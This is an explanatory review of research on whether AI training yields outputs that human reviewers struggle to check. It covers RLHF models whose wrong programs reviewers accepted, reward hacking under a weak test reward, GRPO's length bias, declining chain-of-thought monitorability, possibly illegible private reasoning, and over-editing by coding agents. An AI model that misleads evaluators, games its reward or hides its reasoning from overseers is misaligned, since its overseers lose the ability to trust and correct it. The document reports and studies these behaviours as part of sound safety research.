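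One example fits this account well. Both models wrote incorrect programs for the same problem. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, and reviewers quickly found the mistake because it was in a separate checking function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%. It had no helper functions, just nested loops and if-statements, and reviewers accepted it after it passed every test they wrote.

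In another problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give every customer change. The earlier model's program read the previous two customers' banknotes without checking that there had been two previous customers, and reviewers noticed the missing check. The trained model's program included such checks but was still wrong. The reviewer accepted it after writing five tests, all of which passed.

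These examples don't establish that the complexity caused reviewers to miss errors. Training rewarded the model directly for passing easy tests, so a readable wrong program could also have fooled a reviewer who relied on such tests. The small rise in the number of tests is also weak evidence that reviewers switched from reading to testing. A better experiment would be to rewrite the trained model's wrong programs with helper functions, keeping their behavior identical, and give both versions to new reviewers. If the reviewers caught more errors in the rewritten programs, that would show that the original structure had made errors harder to catch.

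As a control, Wen and colleagues trained another model to pass all of a problem's tests and had people judge its programs for 160 problems. The false acceptance rate rose far less than it had with the two-test reward, and the reviewers' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This suggests that the weak reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Problems with the training setup

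In the question-answering half of the study, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument, with the story in front of them. Their false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after the model was trained with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious faults in the question-answering half of the study. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the model. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it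 could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. When they reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setup that used a reward model trained on general human preferences. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, asked the model to reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

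A further run complicates their explanation. With the new model but the text still missing, accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement clearly depended on the full story. But the run no longer showed reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as accuracy falling as the reward rises. The change of model or the added reasoning must have contributed to that, so the missing text can't be the whole cause of the reward hacking. The original claim about misleading people also requires only that a model learn to argue more persuasively, which it could still do while its accuracy stayed near chance.

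The programming half had milder versions of the same faults. The code cut both problem descriptions and the model's programs at 384 tokens, and roughly a third of the descriptions were longer than that. A program that ran past the limit would probably fail, so training may have favored dense code without helper functions, since leaving them out saves tokens. If cyclomatic complexity is calculated for each function separately, merging helpers into the main program could also raise the score, because all the branches end up in one function. Even so, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

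The control with the full tests supports them on this point. If that model trained under the same token limit, which seems likely, the limit alone can't explain why reviewers accepted so many more wrong programs under the two-test reward. The limit could still explain why the code was dense, and comparing the complexity of the two models' programs would help settle that.

The original team stands by its result. It says that common training software truncates inputs, that many companies can't afford to train on long ones, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates supervisors who have no time to read it. Some real supervision is like that, but the people in the study did have the story, and the paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked it.

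The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so the 47.9% measurement still holds. It is good evidence that rewarding a model for passing two easy tests can produce wrong programs that reviewers accept more often. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF with a reward model that has the information it needs to judge outputs. The question-answering result is weaker evidence still, because the model usually had no way of finding the right answer.

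### Why training can favor long wrong answers

The two-test reward was an incomplete automatic grader, so the same problem could arise when developers train on graded answers without human preferences. Kirchner and colleagues found that even with a complete grader, training for correct answers alone can make solutions harder for people to check. The arithmetic of the training algorithm may partly explain this.

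In GRPO, as the previous section described, answers that beat their group's average get a positive advantage and become likelier, while answers below it get a negative one and become less likely. The standard version also divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length. In simplified form,

push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this division spreads the same total penalty over more tokens when a wrong answer is long.

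Suppose a model writes four answers to a math question. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

| Answer | Push per token, GRPO | Push per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +0.00500 | +0.0005 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | +0.00125 | +0.0005 |
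| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.00500 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00125 | −0.0005 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty that each token of the short wrong answer does. Among correct answers, the bias favors the short one. Over many updates, the model learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

The last column shows Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), the fix that Liu and colleagues propose. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write (1,000 in this example), instead of by each answer's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because their rewards vary little. The corrected figures are smaller overall, but only the differences between rows matter for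 the length bias.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition math with GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, using the same 1-or-0 reward. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the improvement slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. So some of the growth was needless, but some came with improvement, and the length bias doesn't explain that part.

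The problem also appeared in implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that Wen and colleagues used. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five of the popular open-source implementations they checked. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it does no harm because every text sample has the same length.

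This bias gives reviewers with limited time more text to check in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. But a reviewer who knew about the pattern could treat unusual length as a warning. These experiments had no human readers, so they don't establish which effect is larger.

### How readable the reasoning is

Most of the text that models produce after this kind of training is reasoning written before the final answer, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate and correctly formatted answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the model's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and that it began to reconsider earlier steps with phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively".

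Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that training started from, already used these phrases, which researchers had first taken as a sign that the trained model had learned to check itself. The trained model used them more often, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. A visible double-check is therefore not evidence that the answer is right.

A person can usually follow the traces, at least when the answer is correct. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score traces from five reasoning models on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The problems were hard enough that the models probably needed to reason in writing. Average scores ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3-235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader took off points for reasoning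 that was repetitive, circular or convoluted.

Those scores are reassuring about gibberish but are weak evidence about needless complexity, because the scale deliberately doesn't penalize a trace for being long or for exploring dead ends. The researchers also left out every wrong answer, because they wanted to measure readability separately from ability. But only wrong answers can be falsely accepted, and a reader can miss an error even in a trace that is easy to follow.

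People find at least one model's reasoning traces mentally demanding. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed participants questions about short passages, along with an answer and one of four kinds of reasoning trace. Each kind was rated by 25 people. DeepSeek-R1's own traces scored about 3.4 out of 5 for how easy the steps were to follow and 4.65 for mental demand, while summaries of the same traces scored about 4.5 and 2.9. Short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts were rated the easiest to follow and the least demanding.

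The researchers also used each kind of reasoning to train four smaller models. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on R1's original traces, which people rated lowest. The program's traces were among the worst for training, although people liked them best. The study measured readers' opinions of the traces, not whether readers caught errors in them.

### When redundancy helps the checker

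Some of the repetition may help a weaker checker. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models. It gave two much smaller models progressively longer openings of a trace, starting with the first 2%, and tested whether they could finish the problem correctly. It calls their average success rate across these lengths transfer utility. A trace that skips steps should score badly, because the smaller model can't fill the gaps.

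GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, and wrote fairly concise traces, but ranked eleventh on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose traces were among the longest and most repetitive, ranked first. Across models, longer traces tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.68. The ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it.

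The researchers then had small models judge whether whole traces were correct, using math problems that most of the 12 models had got wrong. The judges' F1 score, which rises as judges catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms, was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 0.80 for Kimi-K2's, but only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. In math, the judges also caught a larger share of wrong traces when transfer utility was higher. In logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, traces with higher transfer utility led to fewer false alarms, but the judges caught no more errors. In graduate-level science, any benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the small models didn't know the relevant facts.

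Some of what looks like padding in these traces makes them easier for a weak machine checker to verify, so it isn't needless by the definition used here. A human reader might need less of it, or might tire before benefiting from it. The comparison doesn't show that adding steps to GPT-OSS-120B's traces would help, because the models differ in many other ways. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between transfer utility and the scores of three reward models, so current training is unlikely to favor such steps.

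### Whether strange text is doing anything

Some reasoning is strange as well as long, such as OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Forcing the model to write plainly could make it less accurate if such text is an efficient private code, but developers could remove the text with little harm if it is a by-product. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about these traces, thinks it is a by-product, because an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat the same word and training gave the model no reason to keep writing like a person.

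*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported frequent gibberish from DeepSeek-R1, but much of it came from a faulty installation. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reran the experiment's 100 hard science questions with a different company hosting the model.

| DeepSeek-R1 hosted by | Average illegibility score | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
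|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The gap in accuracy between the original installation and the new one was widest on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish. The original got 78% of those wrong and the new one 48%. In this case, damage to the model caused the strange text. Higher scores mean less readable text, but here the working model was both easier to read and more often right.

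Jose accepted that the hosting had contaminated the results but maintained that garbled reasoning might still help the model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it more. That would be concerning, because a model could then use text that its overseers can't read. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar trouble reproducing the effect in open models and warns against relying on AI graders to detect it. Different graders give inconsistent scores, and some may be marking down Chinese words that make sense in context. So the open models provide little evidence for a useful private code, but they can't rule one out in o3.

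Even when a model's reasoning trace is in plain English, a reader can't easily tell which steps the model needed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defined a step's importance as the change in the model's expected reward when the trace includes that step, and estimated it by running the model many times. A step's wording only partly indicated its importance. An editor who shortens a trace by cutting what looks like padding could therefore remove an important step and keep an unimportant one.

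With the newest models, the larger worry is that they may no longer write out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading companies had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning, and that its traces are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remains readable. The causes may include changes in the models' design as well as their training.

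In a report on a misbehaving agent, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the model's reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals, as Davies and Bearman note. The interpretations are easier to read, but readers also have to check them, because an error in an interpretation could hide an error in the reasoning.

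## How much of AI-written code is unneeded

Needless complexity is easier to measure in code than in prose, because a researcher can remove part of a program and test whether it still works. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much needless code AI models produce. One found that leading models rewrite far more code than a repair needs. The other found that the code in AI agents' patches is about as necessary as the code in developers' patches.

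### Repairs with a known minimum

The one-line bug that GPT-5.4 repaired with 60 new lines comes from the first study, by Zhu and colleagues. To see how common such repairs are, they built 400 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They broke each solution in one or two places, for example by changing < to <= or shifting a list index by one, and kept the broken version only if it failed the tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the tasks require changing only one token, and none requires changing more than two lines.

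Over-editing means changing more existing code than a task requires. Zhu and colleagues measure it by excess edit distance:

excess = d(model's repair, broken code) − d(minimal repair, broken code)

Here d is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments don't count. Suppose a broken function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them. That repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model makes the same replacement and adds 50 tokens of input checks, its repair has a distance of 51/150, or 0.34, and an excess of 0.33.

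A short edit can still tangle the code, so the researchers also report added cognitive complexity, which is the score of the model's repair minus the score of the minimal one. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests. These are the results for six models without extended reasoning:

| Model | Repairs that pass | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
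| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |

The three models that edit least also pass most often, so larger rewrites don't seem to improve correctness, at least as these tests measure it. Larger models don't reliably edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher average excess than the 14-billion-parameter one (0.127 against 0.108). Extended reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others.

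The wording of the request may explain part of the excess. It ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably interpret "complete" as a request to add code. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess by a third, but much of it remained.

### What sets off a rewrite, and what it adds

Some bugs lead to much larger rewrites than others. Zhu and colleagues compared bug types on a larger set of 2,000 broken programs. Errors in slice bounds, where the selected stretch of a list is off by one position, produced the highest average excess, 0.353. They weren't especially hard to fix, since 87.4% of the repairs passed. Models added the most cognitive complexity when repairing inverted conditions, where the code does something exactly when it shouldn't. The researchers suggest that these bugs are ambiguous. A wrong index might be a slip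 or a sign that the function lacks a check for short lists, and the model often adds the check.

They then had GPT-5.5 label the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess, allowing several labels per repair. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code, and 24% added features such as extra plotting.

The most worrying group for a reviewer is the 35% that changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one task, a function logged processor use as one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function save the records as a single list. The repair passed all the tests but would break a program that reads the log line by line. Zhu and colleagues found that other AI models agreed only moderately about which repairs belonged in this group, so the 35% is less certain than the other shares.

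### Easier to review, according to reviewers

Three annotators with five to ten years of development experience compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which models had written them. The two repairs in each pair were for the same broken program. In 94.8% of the pairs where a majority of annotators had a preference, the majority found the repair with less excess edit distance easier to review. Added cognitive complexity predicted the majority's preference less well, matching it in 72.7% of cases, excluding pairs where both repairs had the same score.

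This is good evidence that developers find small repairs easier to review, though the panel had only three people. It doesn't show that developers catch more errors in small repairs, because both repairs in every pair had passed the tests and the annotators weren't looking for faults.

### Removing blocks and rerunning the tests

Real bugs, unlike planted ones, usually have no known minimal repair. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tests each part of a finished patch instead of relying on one. It covers 7,660 successful runs from 18 models working as coding agents, which explore a codebase, run commands and edit files on their own. Of these runs, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The other 932 come from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages.

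The method splits each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. It undoes one block, reruns the task's tests, restores the block and moves on to the next. If the tests fail without a block, that block counts as needed. The patch's score is its necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a date-reading function that should return nothing when it receives empty text. A hypothetical agent submits a patch with four blocks: a type check, a line that logs debugging information, the actual fix and a renamed variable. The tests fail only when the fix is removed, so the patch scores 1/4.

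Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers who originally fixed the issues in SWE-bench Verified. For code alone, the ratio was 0.86. The ratio for whole patches was 2.33, but the models' patches include tests, which the benchmark has removed from the developers' patches.

Goel and colleagues call a patch's test edits and unneeded blocks together its extra edits. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. Tests are included only because the method can't grade them. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so removing an agent's test can't change the result. The total can therefore include useful tests, which aren't needless. On DeepSWE, where agents mostly build new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

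For code alone, average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers on the same tasks. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and three versions of Gemini Flash left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch are unneeded. This average understates the amount of unneeded code because a patch with only one block always scores 1, meaning no blocks are counted as unneeded, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. Counting every block equally across patches, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' are unneeded.

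Almost none of the unneeded code is left over from debugging. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, agents wrote 83% while writing the fix itself and only 154 (about 4%) while exploring or testing ideas. More capable models don't reliably write leaner patches either. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved had almost no correlation with its necessity precision. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code.

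### When the tests miss something

A block can matter even if no test fails without it. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the code around each unneeded block, then ran the scripts with and without the block. Of the 3,559 agent blocks they could check this way, 89% changed the program's behavior, for instance by raising an error on an input that the tests don't cover.

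They also ran the scripts on the developer's version, to see which behavior it shared.

| Agents' unneeded code blocks | Share |
|---|---|
| Developer's version behaves as if the block were there | 35.5% |
| Developer's version behaves as if the block were absent | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or developer's version matches neither | 8.4% |
| Block has no detectable effect | 11.5% |

The first group probably does something the task required but the tests didn't cover. The last group, idle guards and duplicate checks, is the clearest needless complexity, but it makes up only about 3% of all the agents' code blocks. The two groups in between make up roughly 12%. They are harder to review than idle code because they change what the program does in ways that no test checks and that the developer's fix doesn't clearly share.

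A stricter standard uses these results to correct the scores. Under it, a block also counts as needed if the developer's version shares the behavior it adds. That reverses the order of agents and developers:

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| the tests fail, or the developer's version shares its behavior | 0.925 | 0.970 |
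| it changes behavior at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The second standard favors developers because it compares every block with the developer's version. A developer's block counts as needed if it has any effect, while an agent's block must have the *same* effect as the developer's code. The third standard treats both sides alike, and agents again do slightly better, but it gives them credit for behavior nobody requested. None of the three clearly settles whether agents or developers write leaner code. The answer depends on whether an unrequested check for odd input is a burden or a benefit, and Goel and colleagues haven't yet asked human reviewers which blocks they would remove.

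### Why the two studies differ

The two studies used very different tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave models a ten-line function with one or two wrong tokens, so almost anything a model added was excess. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from whole projects, where a correct fix may need several changes and more than one design is reasonable. The agents could also explore the project and run its tests, while the models in the first study had only the function and its description.

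The baselines also differ. Zhu and colleagues compare a model with a perfect repair, whereas Goel and colleagues compare it with a developer, who also adds things the tests don't require. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, less than half of the code in developers' patches was needed to pass the tests. A model can therefore write much more code than the minimum and still add no more unneeded code than a professional does.

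The measures also define excess differently. Edit distance counts every extra token, but necessity precision counts a whole block as needed if any part of it is essential. If GPT-5.4's 60 lines had formed one unbroken block that included the corrected boundary, undoing the block would have brought back the bug and made the tests fail, so the patch would have scored a perfect 1. Necessity precision can also miss excess spread over two blocks. If an agent adds a pointless helper function in one place and calls it in another, deleting the function alone crashes the program, so the function counts as needed even though it and the call could be removed together. The opposite error occurs when an agent adds two duplicate checks. Either can be removed if the other stays, so both count as unneeded even if the program needs one of them.

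The main results of the two studies have no models in common, and most of the models Goel and colleagues tested are newer. Some of the gap could therefore reflect real improvement in the models, but nobody has run the same models through both tests.

The first study is more useful for reviewing small repairs in familiar code, where over-editing is common and easy to recognize, and the second is more useful for reviewing an agent's patch for a whole issue. The large size of such a patch is weak evidence of needless code, since much of it may be tests.

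### Old code left in place

Neither measure is good at detecting code that a patch should have deleted but didn't. Necessity precision covers only the lines a patch changes, so it misses an obsolete branch that the agent never touched. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) looks at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. Models often kept the logic that the developer had deleted, and added guards around it or code to bypass it. Of the attempts that passed the original tests, 33.7% still contained the old code.

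Keeping an old branch and adding a guard to bypass it can be a valid repair, but the next reader then has to understand the old branch, the new guard and when each applies.

Pull requests, the changes that developers submit for review, show a similar pattern. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that on GitHub, a code-sharing site, humans' pull requests removed more code than agents' did. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that humans and agents added similar amounts of code, but that humans removed more and agents' code was significantly more redundant. Agents may receive fewer cleanup tasks, so these comparisons alone don't show that agents tend to avoid deleting code. The SWE-bench result is stronger evidence of that because the models and the developers were solving the same problems.

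### AI-written C++ in production

Benchmarks can't measure how much unneeded code remains after developers at a company edit or reject a model's suggestions. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, tracked 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools record whether a person or an AI model wrote each character, so the researchers didn't have to guess. Their detailed comparison covered C++, a language common in software that has to run fast.

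| Median, C++ | AI-generated | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 89 | 33 |
| Files touched | 3 | 2 |
| Lines per function | 11 | 15 |
| Complexity per function | 3 | 3 |

AI-generated changes were 2.7 times as long as human-written ones, but their functions were slightly shorter and no more complex. Much of the extra length may come from the kind of work developers give to AI. The AI-generated changes contained a higher proportion of new code, and adding a feature takes more lines than adjusting an old one.

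Other details point more directly to needless complexity. AI-generated code used about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to the standard library, a collection of ready-made, tested routines. (The paper's table gives a ratio of about 0.4 for these calls, while its text describes a drop of 30–40%.) Using a loop where a library call would do makes more work for reviewers, who have to trace the loop to see what it does instead of reading the routine's name.

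The usual measures don't count this kind of excess. Removing the loop would break the program, so necessity precision would count the loop as needed. The company's static-analysis tools, which scan code without running it, reported dead, redundant or unused code at 0.97 times the human rate, so almost none of the difference between AI and human code is dead code.

Reviewers objected more often to AI-generated changes than to others. AI-generated changes received 1.92 times as many blocking threads (comments the author has to resolve before submitting the change) and 1.39 times as many comments overall. Neither figure is adjusted for size, and the typical AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long, so reviewers probably raised fewer objections per line.

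The company's developers later reverted AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones, at about 0.9 times the rate. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that automated checks and reviewers stop the serious errors in time. That is plausible, but developers may also give AI safer work, and subtle faults may never lead anyone to revert a change. More objections and fewer reverts therefore don't show whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-generated changes, fewer or the same number.

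### Large comparisons of AI and human code

Comparisons on public code disagree on whether AI writes more code than people do. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extend the earlier Python and Java comparison to C, covering 787,562 human-written functions. They gave AI models the description and first line of each function and asked for the rest. The AI versions had roughly half the lines and cyclomatic complexity of the human ones.

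That result is weak evidence about needless complexity today. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the descriptions averaged only 25 to 40 words or symbols. A human function may contain error handling that its project needs but its description doesn't mention, and a model given only the description can't be expected to include it. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the earlier version of this study, in which the models arguably started from a different task than the human programmers. It attributes much of the conflict among such comparisons to unequal conditions of this kind.

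Studying AI code that developers have already accepted avoids the artificial task but creates a different problem. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for comments that credited an AI tool, and matched each piece of AI code with older human code from the same project. It found only tiny differences in structure. But where possible it used human code within 20% of the AI code's length, so it could hardly have found a large difference in length.

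Their other results are more informative. AI code had a higher proportion of comments, which may help readers or just give them more to read. It also had less duplication (14% of lines, compared with 28% in human code). This doesn't necessarily contradict the redundancy that *More Code, Less Reuse* found in agents' pull requests, because the two studies measure different things. A search for duplicated text can miss a new routine that does the same job as an existing one in different words.

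Mao and colleagues also found that commits (saved sets of changes) involving AI code were smaller than human ones, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports the same of agents' pull requests, but AI-generated changes were larger in the production C++ study. These results can all be right, because developers in different places use AI for different work. For the same reason, we can't tell from the size of AI changes in real projects how much of their code is unneeded.

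### How the excess builds up

A little excess in each change could add up. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion. About 37% of them raised the code's cyclomatic complexity and only 3% lowered it. Most new features need new branches, and without a comparison to human-written code, we can't tell how much of the increase was avoidable. Projects' decisions to accept a request didn't depend on its effect on complexity, so acceptance doesn't seem to have filtered out the added complexity.

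*SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives better evidence that unneeded code accumulates. In each of its 36 problems, an agent repeatedly extends its own program as new requirements arrive. The agents' programs contained a larger fraction of redundant code than a sample of maintained projects, and that fraction grew faster than it did in the projects' histories. Complexity in the agents' programs also became more concentrated over time.

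But the best agent solved only 14.8% of the 196 stages, so a lot of this code comes from programs that don't fully work. Some of the redundancy may be left over from failed attempts. A careful maintainer with working tests would be more likely to reject such code.

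## How code complexity and size affect what human reviewers catch

Researchers have measured how code size and complexity affect review time and missed faults, but nearly always with code that people wrote. Their results apply to AI-written code only to the extent that the difficulty comes from the code itself and not from the reviewer's attitude to its author.

### Small constructs that people misread

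Reviewers have to work out what code does before they can judge whether it is correct, and very small details can mislead them. Researchers call such a detail an atom of confusion, meaning the smallest piece of code that often leaves programmers wrong about its output. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, give the conditional operator as an example. It packs a choice between two values into one line. In C, these two fragments do the same thing:

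```c
/* With the conditional operator */
fee = days > 30 ? 10 : 0;

/* Plain equivalent */
if (days > 30) {
    fee = 10;
} else {
    fee = 0;
}
```

Another example is implicit type conversion. If a programmer stores 19.99 in a whole-number variable, C drops the .99, although nothing on the line indicates rounding. A plain version would explicitly call a truncation function.

In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), 73 participants worked out by hand what short C snippets would output. They made significantly more mistakes on snippets with potentially confusing patterns than on equivalent snippets without them. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) reports that the 2017 team ran a second experiment with 43 participants and larger programs, and again found higher error rates on the confusing versions.

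*Atoms of Confusion in Java* repeated the test in Java with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns studied, students were 2.7 to 56 times as likely to make a mistake when the pattern was present. The top figure is probably an odds ratio, since mistakes can be 56 times as likely only if fewer than 2% of students misread the code without the pattern.

Both versions of each snippet do the same thing, so these experiments are strong evidence that the way code is written can cause misreadings. More people misread the one-line conditional operator than its plain five-line equivalent, so the experiments don't support the idea that shorter code is safer. Training a model only to write less could push it toward the version that more people misread.

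The participants were predicting output, though, not looking for faults. A reviewer who misreads a line might accept a fault or object to correct code. Data from real projects is suggestive but weaker. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* counted occurrences of 15 known confusing patterns in 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one every 23 lines on average. The patterns were strongly correlated with bug-fixing changes. They could be causing bugs, or difficult parts of a program could just be more likely to contain both the patterns and bugs.

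### What complexity scores predict

Atoms of confusion are too small for the usual complexity scores to capture. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) pooled data from earlier comprehension experiments to test whether cognitive complexity, the score that penalizes nesting, predicts how well people understand code. People took longer to understand code with a higher score and rated it as harder, but the results were mixed on whether they also gave more wrong answers about it.

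That pattern makes sense if readers compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an eye-tracking study by Park and colleagues that also found an effect on time. Developers' eyes rested for less time on code that followed a rule to minimize nesting. A reviewer with a deadline may be unable to spend the extra time that difficult code needs, and so could miss faults.

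Scalabrino and colleagues compared many other code metrics with how well developers understood real Java methods, and most of these also predicted understanding poorly. So when an AI model's repair adds a point or two of cognitive complexity, the code will probably take longer to read, but the score alone is weak evidence of whether a reviewer will miss a fault in it.

### Large changes and missed faults

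The best direct evidence on size comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, each reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor they hadn't worked on. All three changes contained planted faults, and there was no time limit.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
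|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Faults | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share of faults found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

The faults differed between the changes, so the overall shares aren't a fair comparison. Baum and colleagues therefore singled out one type of fault that appeared in both the small change and change A, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, a function takes a column's old position and then its new one, but the call passes the new one first. Each line looks fine alone, so a reviewer has to compare the call with the function's definition to see the problem.

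Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) caught the swapped values in the small change. Change A had two faults of this type; 19 reviewers (38%) caught one and 16 (32%) caught the other.

The reviewers had no time limit. They spent 16 seconds a line on the small change. At that pace, change A, one of the large ones, would have taken more than two hours, but they spent about 24 minutes on it. Unlimited time therefore doesn't remove the effect of size if reviewers decide for themselves when to stop.

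Forty-five of the participants also took a test of working memory, which holds information briefly while people think. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the faults that require combining separate parts of the code, such as swapped values. The correlation was modest, at 0.24, and it was essentially zero for faults visible in one place. Review time correlated more strongly, at 0.44, with finding the faults that require combining parts. If large changes had simply overloaded people's memories, the performance of reviewers with low scores should have dropped the most, but the data didn't clearly show that. Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether reviewers were overloaded or chose to put in less effort per line.

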